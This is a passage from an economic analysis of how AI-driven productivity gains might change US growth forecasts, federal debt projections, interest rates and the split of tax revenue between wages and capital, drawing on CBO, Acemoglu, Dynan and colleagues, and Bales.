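A slowdown in data-center construction would be another test. Growth in output per hour should fade soon after the spending levels off if the gains come mostly from building and equipment, but continue if they come from using AI.

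Industry figures could show whether firms that buy AI are gaining or only those that make it. If buyers are gaining, productivity growth at retailers, banks and hospitals would have to speed up after they adopted AI. In 2022, the speed-up came before adoption. To rule out changes in the workforce as the cause, economists would need to compare output per hour among similar workers in the same industry and count the hours worked by unauthorized immigrants.

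The J-curve explanation is the hardest to test because it depends on how much firms spend on retraining and reorganizing, which standard accounts do not separate from other costs. The more that spending has risen, the stronger the case would be that weak TFP figures hide real progress.

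## How forecasters turn task gains into national growth

Economists cannot yet isolate AI's effect in national statistics, so forecasters mostly build their estimates from the bottom up, starting with the tasks that AI makes cheaper. Economists who do this expect AI to add from less than 0.1 to about 1.5 percentage points to annual US growth for a decade. Some people in the AI industry expect total growth of 10% a year or more. Holding the debt at 100% of GDP would take average growth of 3.3%, about 1.5 points more than CBO projects.

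### The task-based formula

Suppose the bakery spends $1,000 a day, of which $100 goes on bookkeeping and ordering. If AI cuts the cost of that work by 30%, the bakery saves $30, or 3% of its total costs. It can now bake the same bread with 3% fewer resources, or about 3% more bread with the resources it had. The same reasoning works for a whole economy:

TFP gain = share of output in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

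Economists call this Hulten's theorem, and it is a good approximation when the changes are small. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied it to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025).

Acemoglu calculated the affected share of output from two numbers. The first, 19.9%, is the share of the economy made up of tasks "exposed" to AI. He worked it out from ratings by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania of how much of each job task AI could do. The second, 23%, is the share of those exposed tasks that he assumed would be worth automating within ten years. For the rest, he assumed an AI system would cost more than it saved.

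The cost saving also comes from two numbers. AI cuts the labor cost of a task by 27%, and labor is 57% of the total cost. The remainder pays for things like offices and computers, which the formula assumes AI doesn't make cheaper. Multiplying the four inputs gives:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

TFP would therefore rise by 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. Acemoglu lowers this to roughly 0.5% because, he argues, AI's early successes came on tasks with a clear right answer and the remaining tasks are harder to learn. GDP would gain more than TFP because firms would also buy more equipment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the GDP gain as 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. By comparison, an economy growing at CBO's 1.8% a year expands by about 20% in ten years.

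### Changing one input at a time

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel released the same year. Aghion and Bunel use the same formula with different inputs, and their estimate of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year is seven to nearly twenty times his. The table shows how Acemoglu's result changes when one input changes and the others stay the same. The 40% figures come from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and 100% is the highest possible value.

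| Input changed | Acemoglu's value | New value | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.7% |
| Share of the economy in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 40% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labor cost | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 100% | 3.1% |
| All three together | | | 9.1% |

Even the last row gives only about 0.9 points a year. Extra investment would add to that, but the inputs would have to change a lot before AI could stabilize the debt.

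The 40% exposure figure includes a group of tasks that Acemoglu left out. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, explains that the raters sorted tasks into five groups and gave a score of 0.5 to those where AI could do 50% to 90% of the work. Acemoglu took the score to mean exactly half, which fell below his cutoff, so he excluded these tasks. Arnon includes them, which fits the raters' definitions better.

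The 23% matters most and is probably the weakest of the four. It comes from a study of computer vision that estimated how often a custom-built camera system would be cheaper than the worker it replaced. A chatbot subscription costs far less to set up than such a system. Arnon also starts from 23% but lets the share rise over time.

Acemoglu's 27% is the midpoint between a 14% gain in customer support and a 40% gain in professional writing, both from trials of early tools. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) replaces it with an average productivity effect of 175%, projecting from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks that the time needed for a task will fall by 8% a year as models improve. Multiplying 175% by 19.9% and 57% gives a gain of about 20% over ten years, or 1.8 points a year, which would be more than enough to hold the debt steady.

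That calculation treats every exposed task as automated because it leaves out the share worth automating. Including that share, 23%, cuts the gain to 4.6%. The calculation also uses 175% as the saving on each task, but no task can save more than 100% of its cost. A worker who produces 175% more per hour saves about 64% of the time on each task. Using 64% and keeping the 23% share gives a gain of 1.7% over ten years. Hulten's theorem is a rule for small changes, and for changes this large the result depends heavily on whether the input is expressed as extra output or time saved.

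### How fast adoption spreads the gain

The formula gives the total gain but not its timing. Arnon estimates the timing by assuming that firms adopt AI about as fast as they adopted earlier office technology, which 40% to 50% of workers were using within a decade. On that assumption, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and a peak of 0.2 in 2032. The boost then fades because firms have already automated the tasks worth automating. TFP and GDP are 1.5% higher by 2035 than they would be without AI, and 3.7% higher by 2075.

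Almost all of that is a one-time rise in the level of output. Annual growth stays just under 0.04 points higher because the industries that use AI most were already improving faster than others and become a larger part of the economy. Not everyone expects those industries' share to grow. OECD economists have estimated that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth, and they warn that industries with little AI may hold the total down.

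The Penn Wharton team also estimates that AI would reduce deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035, a figure it calls very preliminary. That is about a twentieth of the $8.2 trillion that Shuppy and Moller say it would take to bring the deficit down to 3% of GDP.

### What economists expect when asked directly

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts instead of calculating their own. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

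The median economist expects GDP to grow 2.5% a year in the five years to 2030, and at the same rate around 2050. Most official and private forecasts for the period to 2030 are close to 2%. TFP growth is expected to rise only from about 1.0% to 1.2% by 2030, roughly half the acceleration during the late-1990s computer boom.

Press coverage of a later Yale Budget Lab study describes 2.5% as labor productivity growth. Fortune called it the surveyed economists' median expectation under moderate AI adoption, and Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) compared it with the 1.8% of the past decade. In the survey paper, however, the headline 2.5% is GDP growth. The difference matters less than usual because the workforce will barely grow. Either way, 2.5% leaves the economy about 0.8 points short of the threshold.

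Karger and colleagues also asked for growth forecasts under three scenarios for how capable AI might be by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an expert five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. The economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%.

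Even under rapid progress, with machines outperforming people at most tasks, the median economist expects growth of 3.3% a year to 2030, just enough to keep the debt ratio from rising, and 3.5% around 2050. The 2050 forecast is very uncertain, with an 80% range of 1.0% to 7.0%. Economists also expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, so output per worker would have to grow faster than GDP.

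In their written explanations, the economists mostly pointed to the slow spread of earlier technologies such as electricity and cars. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars and shortages of chips and power. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, that several doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

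Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) highlights that only 5.2% of the variance in growth forecasts comes from different views of how capable AI will become. Nearly all of it comes from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy. If that is right, impressive new models will not settle the disagreement over growth.

### The forecasts beside the 3.3% threshold

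CBO's growth forecast of 1.8% already includes the 0.1 points a year it expects from AI, which Third Way describes as faster TFP growth. Without AI, growth would be about 1.7%. The last column of the table adds each forecast's AI effect to that 1.7%, except in the survey's row, because its respondents forecast total growth. The Goldman Sachs row refers to a 2023 report in which the bank's economists estimated how much labor generative AI could free up and assumed that most of the displaced workers would find other jobs.

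| Forecast | Horizon | AI's effect per year | Method | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years | TFP +0.05 to 0.07 points | Task formula | 1.8% to 1.9% |
| CBO | 2026–2036 | TFP +0.1 points | Judgment built into the budget baseline | 1.8% |
| Arnon, Penn Wharton | To 2035 | TFP +0.15 points on average | Task formula with an adoption schedule | 1.8% to 1.9% |
| Aghion and Bunel | Ten years | TFP +0.5 to 1.3 points | Task formula with higher inputs | 2.2% to 3.0% |
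| Goldman Sachs | Ten years after AI is in wide use | Labor productivity +1.5 points | Labor freed by automation | 3.2% |
| Karger and colleagues, median economist | 2025–2029 | Not separated | Survey | 2.5% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 2025–2029 | Not separated | Survey | 3.3% |

None of the calculated forecasts reaches 3.3%, though two come close. Aghion and Bunel's range counts only TFP. If extra investment by firms raised the gain by a quarter, the top of their range would reach the threshold. Goldman Sachs's forecast falls short by a tenth of a percentage point, but its ten years begin only once AI is in wide use, and the debt keeps growing until then.

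### Why the low forecasts may be too low

The savings estimates in these formulas come from studies of old tools. Arnon's 25% is an average over seven studies, most of which tested systems released by 2023. Two of the seven measured hiring results instead of savings. One tested an algorithm that helped job applicants with their résumés, and the other tested a voice agent that interviewed applicants. None of the seven covers today's coding agents.

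Those agents have improved quickly. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours. One more doubling would take them past the five-day software jobs in the survey's moderate scenario for 2030. But that scenario requires AI to do nearly all such jobs as cheaply and reliably as a person, whereas a model fails half the tasks at its time horizon.

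Progress is slower where nobody can check the answer automatically. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much office work is more like these tasks than like programming. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, still argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that a lack of basic learning abilities limits how productive current models are.

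The formula also leaves out research. It assumes a fixed list of tasks and a one-time fall in the cost of some of them. If AI helped people invent new products and methods faster, TFP could keep growing faster for as long as the inventions continued. Aghion and Bunel make the same distinction and expect the boost to fade unless AI automates the production of ideas.

The clearest evidence of AI speeding up research comes from AI companies. In November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic, which had given it unusual access. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speedup. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement,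 AI building better AI.) Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, writes that he now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could still slow them down later. Faster AI research would also not immediately speed up economic growth, because firms would first have to adopt its results.

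### Why the rest of the economy may hold AI back

Suppose a house costs $300,000 to build, of which $60,000 pays for design, permits and scheduling. If AI did that work for free, the house would cost $240,000, and the same money would build 25% more houses. After that, an AI ten times better at design would add nothing until a machine could also pour the foundations. Economists call the steps that resist automation "weak links".

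Charles Jones of Stanford has made this argument most fully. In a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes, AI can automate both production and research, but growth stays slow because the economy needs every kind of task, and the ones left to people improve only gradually. The same paper describes a model by Davidson and co-authors in which growth can run away despite these bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Both models include bottlenecks, so the dispute is over how quickly automation spreads.

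By a rough calculation, weak links rule out decades of explosive growth but not the 1.5 extra points of annual growth that the debt requires. Arnon estimates that 40% of US labor income is exposed to AI. If AI did all of that work for free and the workers moved to the other 60%, output would rise by about two-thirds. That would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth if it happened over ten years, or 1.7 points over thirty. Acemoglu's forecast is much lower than this ceiling, mainly because he expects firms to automate a small part of the exposed work and save only about a quarter of the labor on it.

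Physical work is the largest weak link. Arnon estimates that AI could do about three-quarters of the work in office support and 63% in computing, but only 9% in construction and 3% in cleaning and groundskeeping. Health care, whose costs drive much of the federal budget, is in between, at 23% for doctors, nurses and other practitioners. Robots could raise these shares, but somebody first has to build the robots and the factories that make them.

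History also gives reason for caution. Jones points out that US income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers. None of them was followed by a lasting jump in the growth rate. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them, in which case AI may be what keeps it at 2%. Adding CBO's 0.3% population growth gives GDP growth of about 2.3%, which is above CBO's forecast but a percentage point below the threshold.

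### The forecasters of explosive growth

Some people in the industry think growth will soon break with this history. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s. Moll and Imas (2026) interpret this as growth of 100% a year in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* At any of these rates, the debt ratio would fall quickly, even with large deficits.

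The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas collected these predictions to reject them. They agree that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They see 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. That is far above anything in the table and more than enough to stabilize the debt. It might also bring the deficit down to 3% of GDP, which would require 4.4% growth. The economist Gad Levanon expects 3% to 4% growth through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

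The AI experts in the survey by Karger and colleagues were also more restrained than the industry's best-known figures. Their median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5%, the same as the economists'. The two groups differed clearly only in their forecasts for 2050 under rapid AI progress, with the AI experts at 5.3% and the economists at 3.5%. A separate public wager pays out if real US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against.

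Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, belongs to neither camp. In 2024 he and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth and gave it roughly even odds by 2100 if AI becomes able to replace human labor broadly. In November 2026 he debated the timing on Patel's podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed most about what researchers call a software-only singularity. In that scenario, AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computers, and each improvement helps it find the next, so that years of progress happen in months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil saw around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel had expected them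 to disagree more. Both think even 20% is high enough to need a serious plan.

Neither figure is a forecast of GDP, but Erdil's timeline still matters for the debt. His median date for full automation is 2040. In CBO's baseline, the Social Security retirement fund runs out in 2032 and the debt reaches 120% of GDP by 2036.

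## How faster growth changes the federal budget

If AI raised TFP growth by half a percentage point a year for three decades, US debt would reach about 136% of GDP in 2056 instead of the projected 175%. Most of the improvement would come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, and Congress may not hold spending down that way. Interest rates could make the gain larger or eliminate it.

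### Half a point of extra growth for thirty years

The estimate comes from *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). The paper builds on projections from CBO, which Elmendorf directed from 2009 to 2015. In its first scenario, AI raises TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector from 1.1% a year, the average CBO projects for the next three decades, to 1.6%.

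CBO bases its long-run TFP forecast on a weighted average of the past 25 years and then adjusts for anything unusual, according to *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz 2025), a CBO presentation. One adjustment adds the 0.1 points a year that CBO expects from AI over the coming decade. The half point in the scenario is in addition to that.

The nonfarm business sector produces about three-quarters of GDP, so the direct effect on GDP growth is 0.38 percentage points a year. Higher productivity also leads firms to invest more, raising the total to about half a point. GDP is 5% larger than in CBO's baseline after ten years, 10% larger after twenty and 16% larger after thirty. Wages and profits rise in proportion for rich and poor alike, and AI does not reduce the number of workers, although it does in some of the paper's other scenarios.

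Dynan and colleagues trace the effect on the debt through tax revenue, spending on programs, the weight of existing debt, and interest rates.

### Tax revenue

Revenue rises as a share of GDP only if it grows faster than the economy. Federal income tax revenue does this because tax bracket thresholds rise with prices, not wages, and some thresholds do not rise at all.

Under a simple income tax of 10% on the first $50,000 and 20% on anything above that, a worker earning $60,000 pays $7,000, or 11.7% of income. If the threshold rises only with prices, and AI raises the worker's pay by 10% while prices don't change, the threshold stays at $50,000. The tax on $66,000 is $8,200, or 12.4%. If the threshold rose with wages instead, it would move to $55,000 and the worker would still pay 11.7%.

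As real incomes grow, a larger share of income is taxed at higher rates, which economists call bracket creep. Its effect on the whole budget is small. CBO projected that an extra half a percentage point of TFP growth a year would raise revenue by 0.14% of GDP after three decades. Payroll and corporate income taxes limit the effect because their rates are mostly flat.

### Spending on benefits and programs

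Social Security, the largest program, ties a new retiree's first payment to average wages, so that payment rises with productivity. After that, the retiree's payments rise only with prices.

In the scenario, someone who retires in 2056 would receive about 16% more than in the baseline, because wages are 16% higher by then. Someone who retired in 2046 would receive about 10% more, and someone who retired in 2036 about 5% more. If there were equal numbers of each, Social Security would cost about 10% more in an economy 16% larger. On these rough numbers, the program would cost about 5.7% of GDP in 2056, compared with the 6.0% CBO expects.

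The projected effect of faster growth on health spending depends as much on CBO's forecasting method as on the law. CBO assumes that Medicare's cost per person rises in the long run with GDP per person, plus an extra amount for health costs that outgrow the economy. Faster growth therefore makes Medicare more expensive. But when CBO tests faster growth, it leaves Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years, so total spending rises by less than GDP. CBO treats Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, in a similar way. Higher incomes also leave fewer people poor enough to qualify, so Medicaid spending falls slightly further behind GDP.

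CBO assumes that faster growth doesn't change spending on food aid, veterans' benefits or subsidies for private health insurance. Dynan and colleagues think this slightly overstates spending, since fewer people would qualify for aid in a richer country.

Dynan and colleagues disagree more with CBO about discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. In its tests of faster growth, CBO keeps this spending at the same dollar amounts as in its baseline, so it falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.0% in 2056. Dynan and colleagues find that implausible, because neither defense nor other discretionary spending has shown a trend relative to GDP in recent decades. They assume that discretionary spending rises with inflation for ten years and, after a five-year transition, with GDP. Under these assumptions, it falls to 4.5% of GDP.

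### Existing debt and interest rates

Faster growth makes existing debt smaller relative to GDP, because GDP rises while the dollars owed stay the same. But faster growth tends to raise interest rates, so the government pays more on new borrowing and on the old debt it refinances.

The effects of faster growth and higher interest rates on existing debt largely cancel out, because they depend on the gap between the two rates. If both rise by half a point, the gap does not change. The government still keeps some of the gain from faster growth for a while, because it pays the old interest rate on each bond until it matures.

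CBO expects interest rates to rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does. With that assumption, the four effects add up as follows.

| Source of the change | Effect on debt in 2056, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Spending other than interest grows more slowly than GDP | −30 points |
| Revenue grows slightly faster than GDP | −2 points |
| Existing debt shrinks relative to GDP, after higher interest rates | −7 points |
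| Total | −39 points |

The total offsets about half of the 74-point rise in debt in CBO's baseline, so debt would still climb from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 136% in 2056.

Revenue's role looks small in the table because everything is measured as a share of GDP. In dollars, revenue in 2056 would be about 17% higher than in the baseline, and spending would rise by much less. The debt ratio improves because the government taxes the extra output and doesn't spend all of the added revenue.

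### Why Congress may not let it happen

Dynan and colleagues warn that the budget improvement from faster growth may be "at least partly illusory" because, over long periods, Congress has kept taxes and most programs growing roughly in line with the economy. Federal revenue, nondefense discretionary spending, and spending on benefit programs other than Social Security and the large health programs have shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades. Defense spending has shown no trend for three decades.

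For the full 39-point gain to appear, Congress would have to break that habit. Retirees would fall further behind workers, and people would pay a larger share of their income in tax. Spending on transportation, education and research would shrink relative to private spending. Some of this is easy to defend, because benefits could guarantee a minimum income without keeping pace with wages, and many retirees own shares that an AI boom would make more valuable. People would also be much better off, with annual income per person $20,800 higher by 2054 in CBO's 2024 test of faster growth, according to the American Action Forum.

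But many public services would cost more to provide. If AI raises pay across the economy, a veterans' hospital has to pay its nurses more to keep them, even if each nurse treats no more patients than before. A budget that rises only with prices would then buy less care.

If GDP is 5% larger after ten years of faster growth but discretionary spending has not changed, the government saves roughly a quarter of a percent of GDP a year. Over the next two decades, that adds up to about 5 of the 30 points in the table, before interest. The saving would disappear if Congress let discretionary spending grow with the economy from the start. The Social Security saving is safer because it follows from a benefit formula that Congress has kept since 1977.

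The baseline already assumes that Congress will depart from its past tax and spending patterns. In 2023, CBO projected that if revenue and discretionary spending stayed at their 30-year average shares of GDP, debt would exceed 250% of GDP by 2053, compared with 181% in that year's baseline. AI growth could lower the debt ratio a great deal relative to the baseline, but Congress was never likely to follow that path.

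Dynan and colleagues doubt that rising incomes make it easier to raise taxes or cut benefits. Median personal income in the United States is more than 50% higher than it was half a century ago, after inflation, yet few voters support either. The budget surpluses of the late 1990s also did not last. In 2001 CBO projected surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion, but Bales notes that tax cuts, two wars, a financial crisis and a pandemic wiped them out. Part of that loss came from Congress's decision to cut taxes.

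### Why other models find larger gains

CBO has also estimated the effect of faster productivity growth several times. In *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* (2025), its baseline showed debt at 156% of GDP in 2055. If productivity grew half a percentage point faster each year, debt would be 113%, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* That 43-point drop is slightly larger than the 39 points that Dynan and colleagues found, probably because of different assumptions about discretionary spending. By 2056, their assumption makes annual spending half a percent of GDP higher than CBO's does. If that gap opens steadily over twenty years, it adds about 5 points to the debt.

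The private capital firm Apollo suggested that AI "could solve the US fiscal problem", and CBO's 113% figure shows why investors might hope so. But CBO tested faster productivity growth from any cause and did not forecast that AI would deliver it. In the 2023 edition, half a point of faster growth lowered debt by 44 points, slightly less than the 47 points that half a point of slower growth added.

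In a study for the German development bank KfW, Bales finds a stronger effect. Removing the 0.1 points that AI adds to annual growth in CBO's baseline leaves debt at 185% of GDP in 2056. If AI instead raises annual productivity growth by 0.2 points, debt reaches 161%, and with a 0.4-point increase, it reaches 139%. The table shows how much each extra tenth of a point of growth lowers debt after 30 years in each model. CBO and Dynan and colleagues measure TFP growth in private business, but an extra tenth of a point of that adds about a tenth of a point to GDP growth, so the rows are roughly comparable.

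| Model | Extra growth a year | Interest rates | Debt without extra growth | Debt with extra growth | Reduction for each tenth of a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, 2025 | 0.5 points | Rise with growth | 156% | 113% | 8.6 points |
| Dynan and colleagues | 0.5 points | Rise with growth | 175% | 136% | 7.8 points |
| Dynan and colleagues | 0.5 points | Unchanged | 175% | 124% | 10.2 points |
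| Bales | 0.2 points | Unchanged | 185% | 161% | 12.0 points |
| Bales | 0.4 points | Unchanged | 185% | 139% | 11.5 points |
| Bales | 0.4 points | Fall | 185% | 113% | 18.0 points |

Much of the difference between the two models comes from interest rates. Bales holds the rate at 4.3% however fast the economy grows. When Dynan and colleagues also leave rates at their baseline level, their scenario lowers debt by a further 12 points, and the gap narrows to less than two points for each tenth of a percentage point of growth.

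Most of the rest probably comes from revenue. Bales assumes revenue rises 1.53% for each extra 1% of GDP. In an economy 16% larger, that would raise revenue by about 1.5% of GDP, roughly ten times CBO's estimate. In the KfW scenario with 0.4 points of extra growth, revenue accounts for roughly two-fifths of the improvement in the primary deficit. Dynan and colleagues attribute only 2 of their 39 points to revenue.

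The exponent of 1.53 looks too high. Bales credits it to Lustig, Kung and Paron, but they also estimate that revenue rises as GDP to the power of 1.07, which gives almost the same result as CBO's. After inflation, the US economy is about five times as large as it was six decades ago. If revenue had risen as GDP to the power of 1.53 and Congress had never cut taxes, revenue would have grown from about 17% of GDP to about 40%. Bales acknowledges that the exponent would be much lower if Congress cut tax rates or tied the brackets to wages.

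The models also differ on health spending. Bales argues that Medicare and Medicaid costs depend on the number of retirees and not on GDP, while CBO expects the cost per person to rise with GDP per person after the first decade. The KfW model assumes the gains start immediately. If they started in 2030 instead, there would be no relief before then. Even with 0.4 percentage points of extra growth, interest would cost 5.8% of GDP in 2056, compared with 3.2% today and 8.0% without AI.

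### Would AI raise or lower interest rates?

Standard growth theory, which CBO's assumption follows, predicts that faster productivity growth raises interest rates, because companies want to borrow more to build data centers and power plants while households save less. Households save less when they expect higher incomes or when their shares have already gained value. CBO also assumes that slower growth lowers rates. Its 2024 edition paired productivity growth half a point slower with interest rates half a point lower, according to the American Action Forum.

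AI could also push interest rates down. Dynan and colleagues note that a US boom might attract foreign savings. Lustig, Kung and Paron found that when companies announced new AI models, bond investors expected less inflation and accepted a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds, both of which would tend to lower yields. If the government borrows less, its bonds also become scarcer, and investors who want a safe asset will accept a lower return.

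Bales tests an extreme version, in which each extra 0.1 percentage points of growth lowers the ten-year yield by 0.3 points. With 0.4 points of extra growth, the yield falls from 4.3% to 3.1%, and debt reaches 113% of GDP in 2056 instead of 139%. Bales calls this an upper bound and says it conflicts with standard theory. Market reactions to an announcement also reflect investors' views that day, which are weak evidence about the next thirty years.

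Long-run studies that Bales cites have found only a weak link between productivity growth and interest rates. If that pattern holds, the best guess may lie between the rising rates in CBO's analysis and the falling rates in Bales's. Debt would then end up near 124% of GDP, which is what Dynan and colleagues found when they held rates constant.

### Warsh's argument and the Fed's decisions

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, has argued that AI should allow lower interest rates. Before taking the job, he called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes" (Quartz). Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, has made a similar argument.

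The argument is that when productivity rises across the economy, pay can rise without pushing up prices, so the Fed has less reason to keep interest rates high. A baker who earns $20 an hour and makes 25 loaves in that time costs the owner 80 cents a loaf in wages. If AI helps the baker make 26 loaves, the owner can raise the wage to $20.80 and each loaf still costs 80 cents. Warsh adds that the Fed should not wait for proof in the statistics, because they describe the past. The model is Alan Greenspan, who as Fed chair held off raising rates for much of the late-1990s boom because he believed productivity was improving, though the Fed did raise them in 1999 and 2000.

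Critics mostly object to the timing. Companies have to build data centers before anyone can use them, so AI adds to demand for chips, electricity and construction workers before it adds much to output. Levin (2026) argues in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* that Warsh's thesis is a bet on the long run, while AI is adding to inflation now. Robert Kaplan, a former president of the Dallas Fed, told Quartz that Warsh might be able to start making the case for rate cuts in late 2026 or 2027. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab doesn't expect AI to slow inflation noticeably until after Trump leaves office.

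Data from 2026 partly support Warsh. Mutikani reported that labor costs per unit of output rose only 1.8% over the year to the third quarter and fell at an annual rate of 2.0% in that quarter. Wages are therefore not driving inflation. But consumer prices rose 4.2% over the year to May, twice the Fed's target, and inflation picked up again in October. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that many of Warsh's colleagues blame the data-center boom.

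The Fed has responded to inflation rather than to hopes of an AI boom. In September it voted 12–0, with Warsh in favor, to raise its policy rate by a quarter point to a range of 3.75% to 4%, the first increase in three years (Rogers 2026, *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*). Fed officials did not expect to cut rates before 2028 (Roytburg 2026, *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*). On December 8, Mutikani reported that economists expected another quarter-point increase the next day and that markets leaned toward one more in January.

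These increases don't cleanly test Warsh's theory. CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023* attributes the September decision to inflation from soaring energy prices. AI could be holding down some costs while oil and data centers push others up. Warsh has become more cautious. In a November speech, he said that AI might speed up the discovery of new ideas and keep growth above its long-run average, but warned that disappointing returns on AI investment could cause a slowdown and higher unemployment. The Fed would probably cut rates in that case, but the budget would gain little because tax revenue would fall.

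The Fed controls only very short-term rates, but the cost of the debt depends heavily on the yields investors demand on longer bonds. If the Fed cut rates in the hope of productivity gains that never came, investors might expect more inflation and demand higher yields. Bales calls such a cut a potentially costly long-term error.

The ten-year yield was above 5% in October, well above the 4.3% in the KfW model. If interest rates rose gradually to one percentage point above CBO's baseline, as in its projection for Senator Merkley, the debt-to-GDP ratio would be 47 percentage points higher by 2056. That is more than the 39 points that an extra half-point of TFP growth would take off.

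## Lower taxes on capital and the new costs AI could bring

If AI raised TFP growth by one percentage point a year and all the gains went to owners of capital, US debt in 2056 would be 49 percentage points of GDP lower than CBO projects. A half-point increase in TFP growth would lower debt by the same amount if high earners received part of the gains as wages, because the government taxes profits less heavily than wages. The government may also have to support people who lose their jobs to AI. A Brookings model suggests that side effects like these could offset more than half of the deficit reduction from an AI boom.

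### How the United States taxes wages and profits

The top federal income tax rate on wages is 37%. As Axios notes, the corporate rate is 21%, and the top rate on long-term capital gains, the profits from selling shares or other assets, is 23.8%. Wages also bear payroll taxes of about 15%, although the Social Security part applies only up to a maximum salary. Many shareholders pay less than the capital gains rate because they hold their shares in tax-protected retirement accounts or charitable endowments.

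Suppose AI brings the design studio an extra $10,000. If the owner pays it to a designer whose top income tax rate is 20%, the government collects about $3,500 in income and payroll taxes. If the studio keeps the money as profit, it pays $2,100 in corporate tax. The owner owes tax on the remaining $7,900 only when she sells her shares, and if she holds them until she dies, her heirs never pay income tax on that gain. If the studio buys new computers with the money, it can deduct their cost and may owe almost no tax on the $10,000 that year.

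Taxes on labor provide about two-thirds of federal revenue, according to the RAND brief *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026). Corporate taxes provide only around 6%, according to *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026).

Taxes on capital can still raise a lot of revenue during a boom. Bove cites earlier Brookings research showing that capital gains taxes were the largest source of extra revenue in the 1990s. That extra revenue disappeared within a decade, so it is a poor basis for long-term budget plans.

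### When owners take all the gains

In the scenario from the previous section, half a point of extra TFP growth raises everyone's income proportionally, and debt falls by 39 points. Dynan and colleagues also tested what happens when fewer people benefit.

| Who receives the extra income | Extra TFP growth a year | Workers displaced | Reduction in debt by 2056, as a share of GDP | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
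| Everyone, in proportion to income | 0.5 points | None | 39 points | 136% |
| Top fifth of households, as wages and capital income | 0.5 points | None | 49 points | 126% |
| The same, with job losses | 0.5 points | 2% | About 49 points | About 126% |
| Top fifth, as capital income only | 1 point | 6% | 49 points | 126% |
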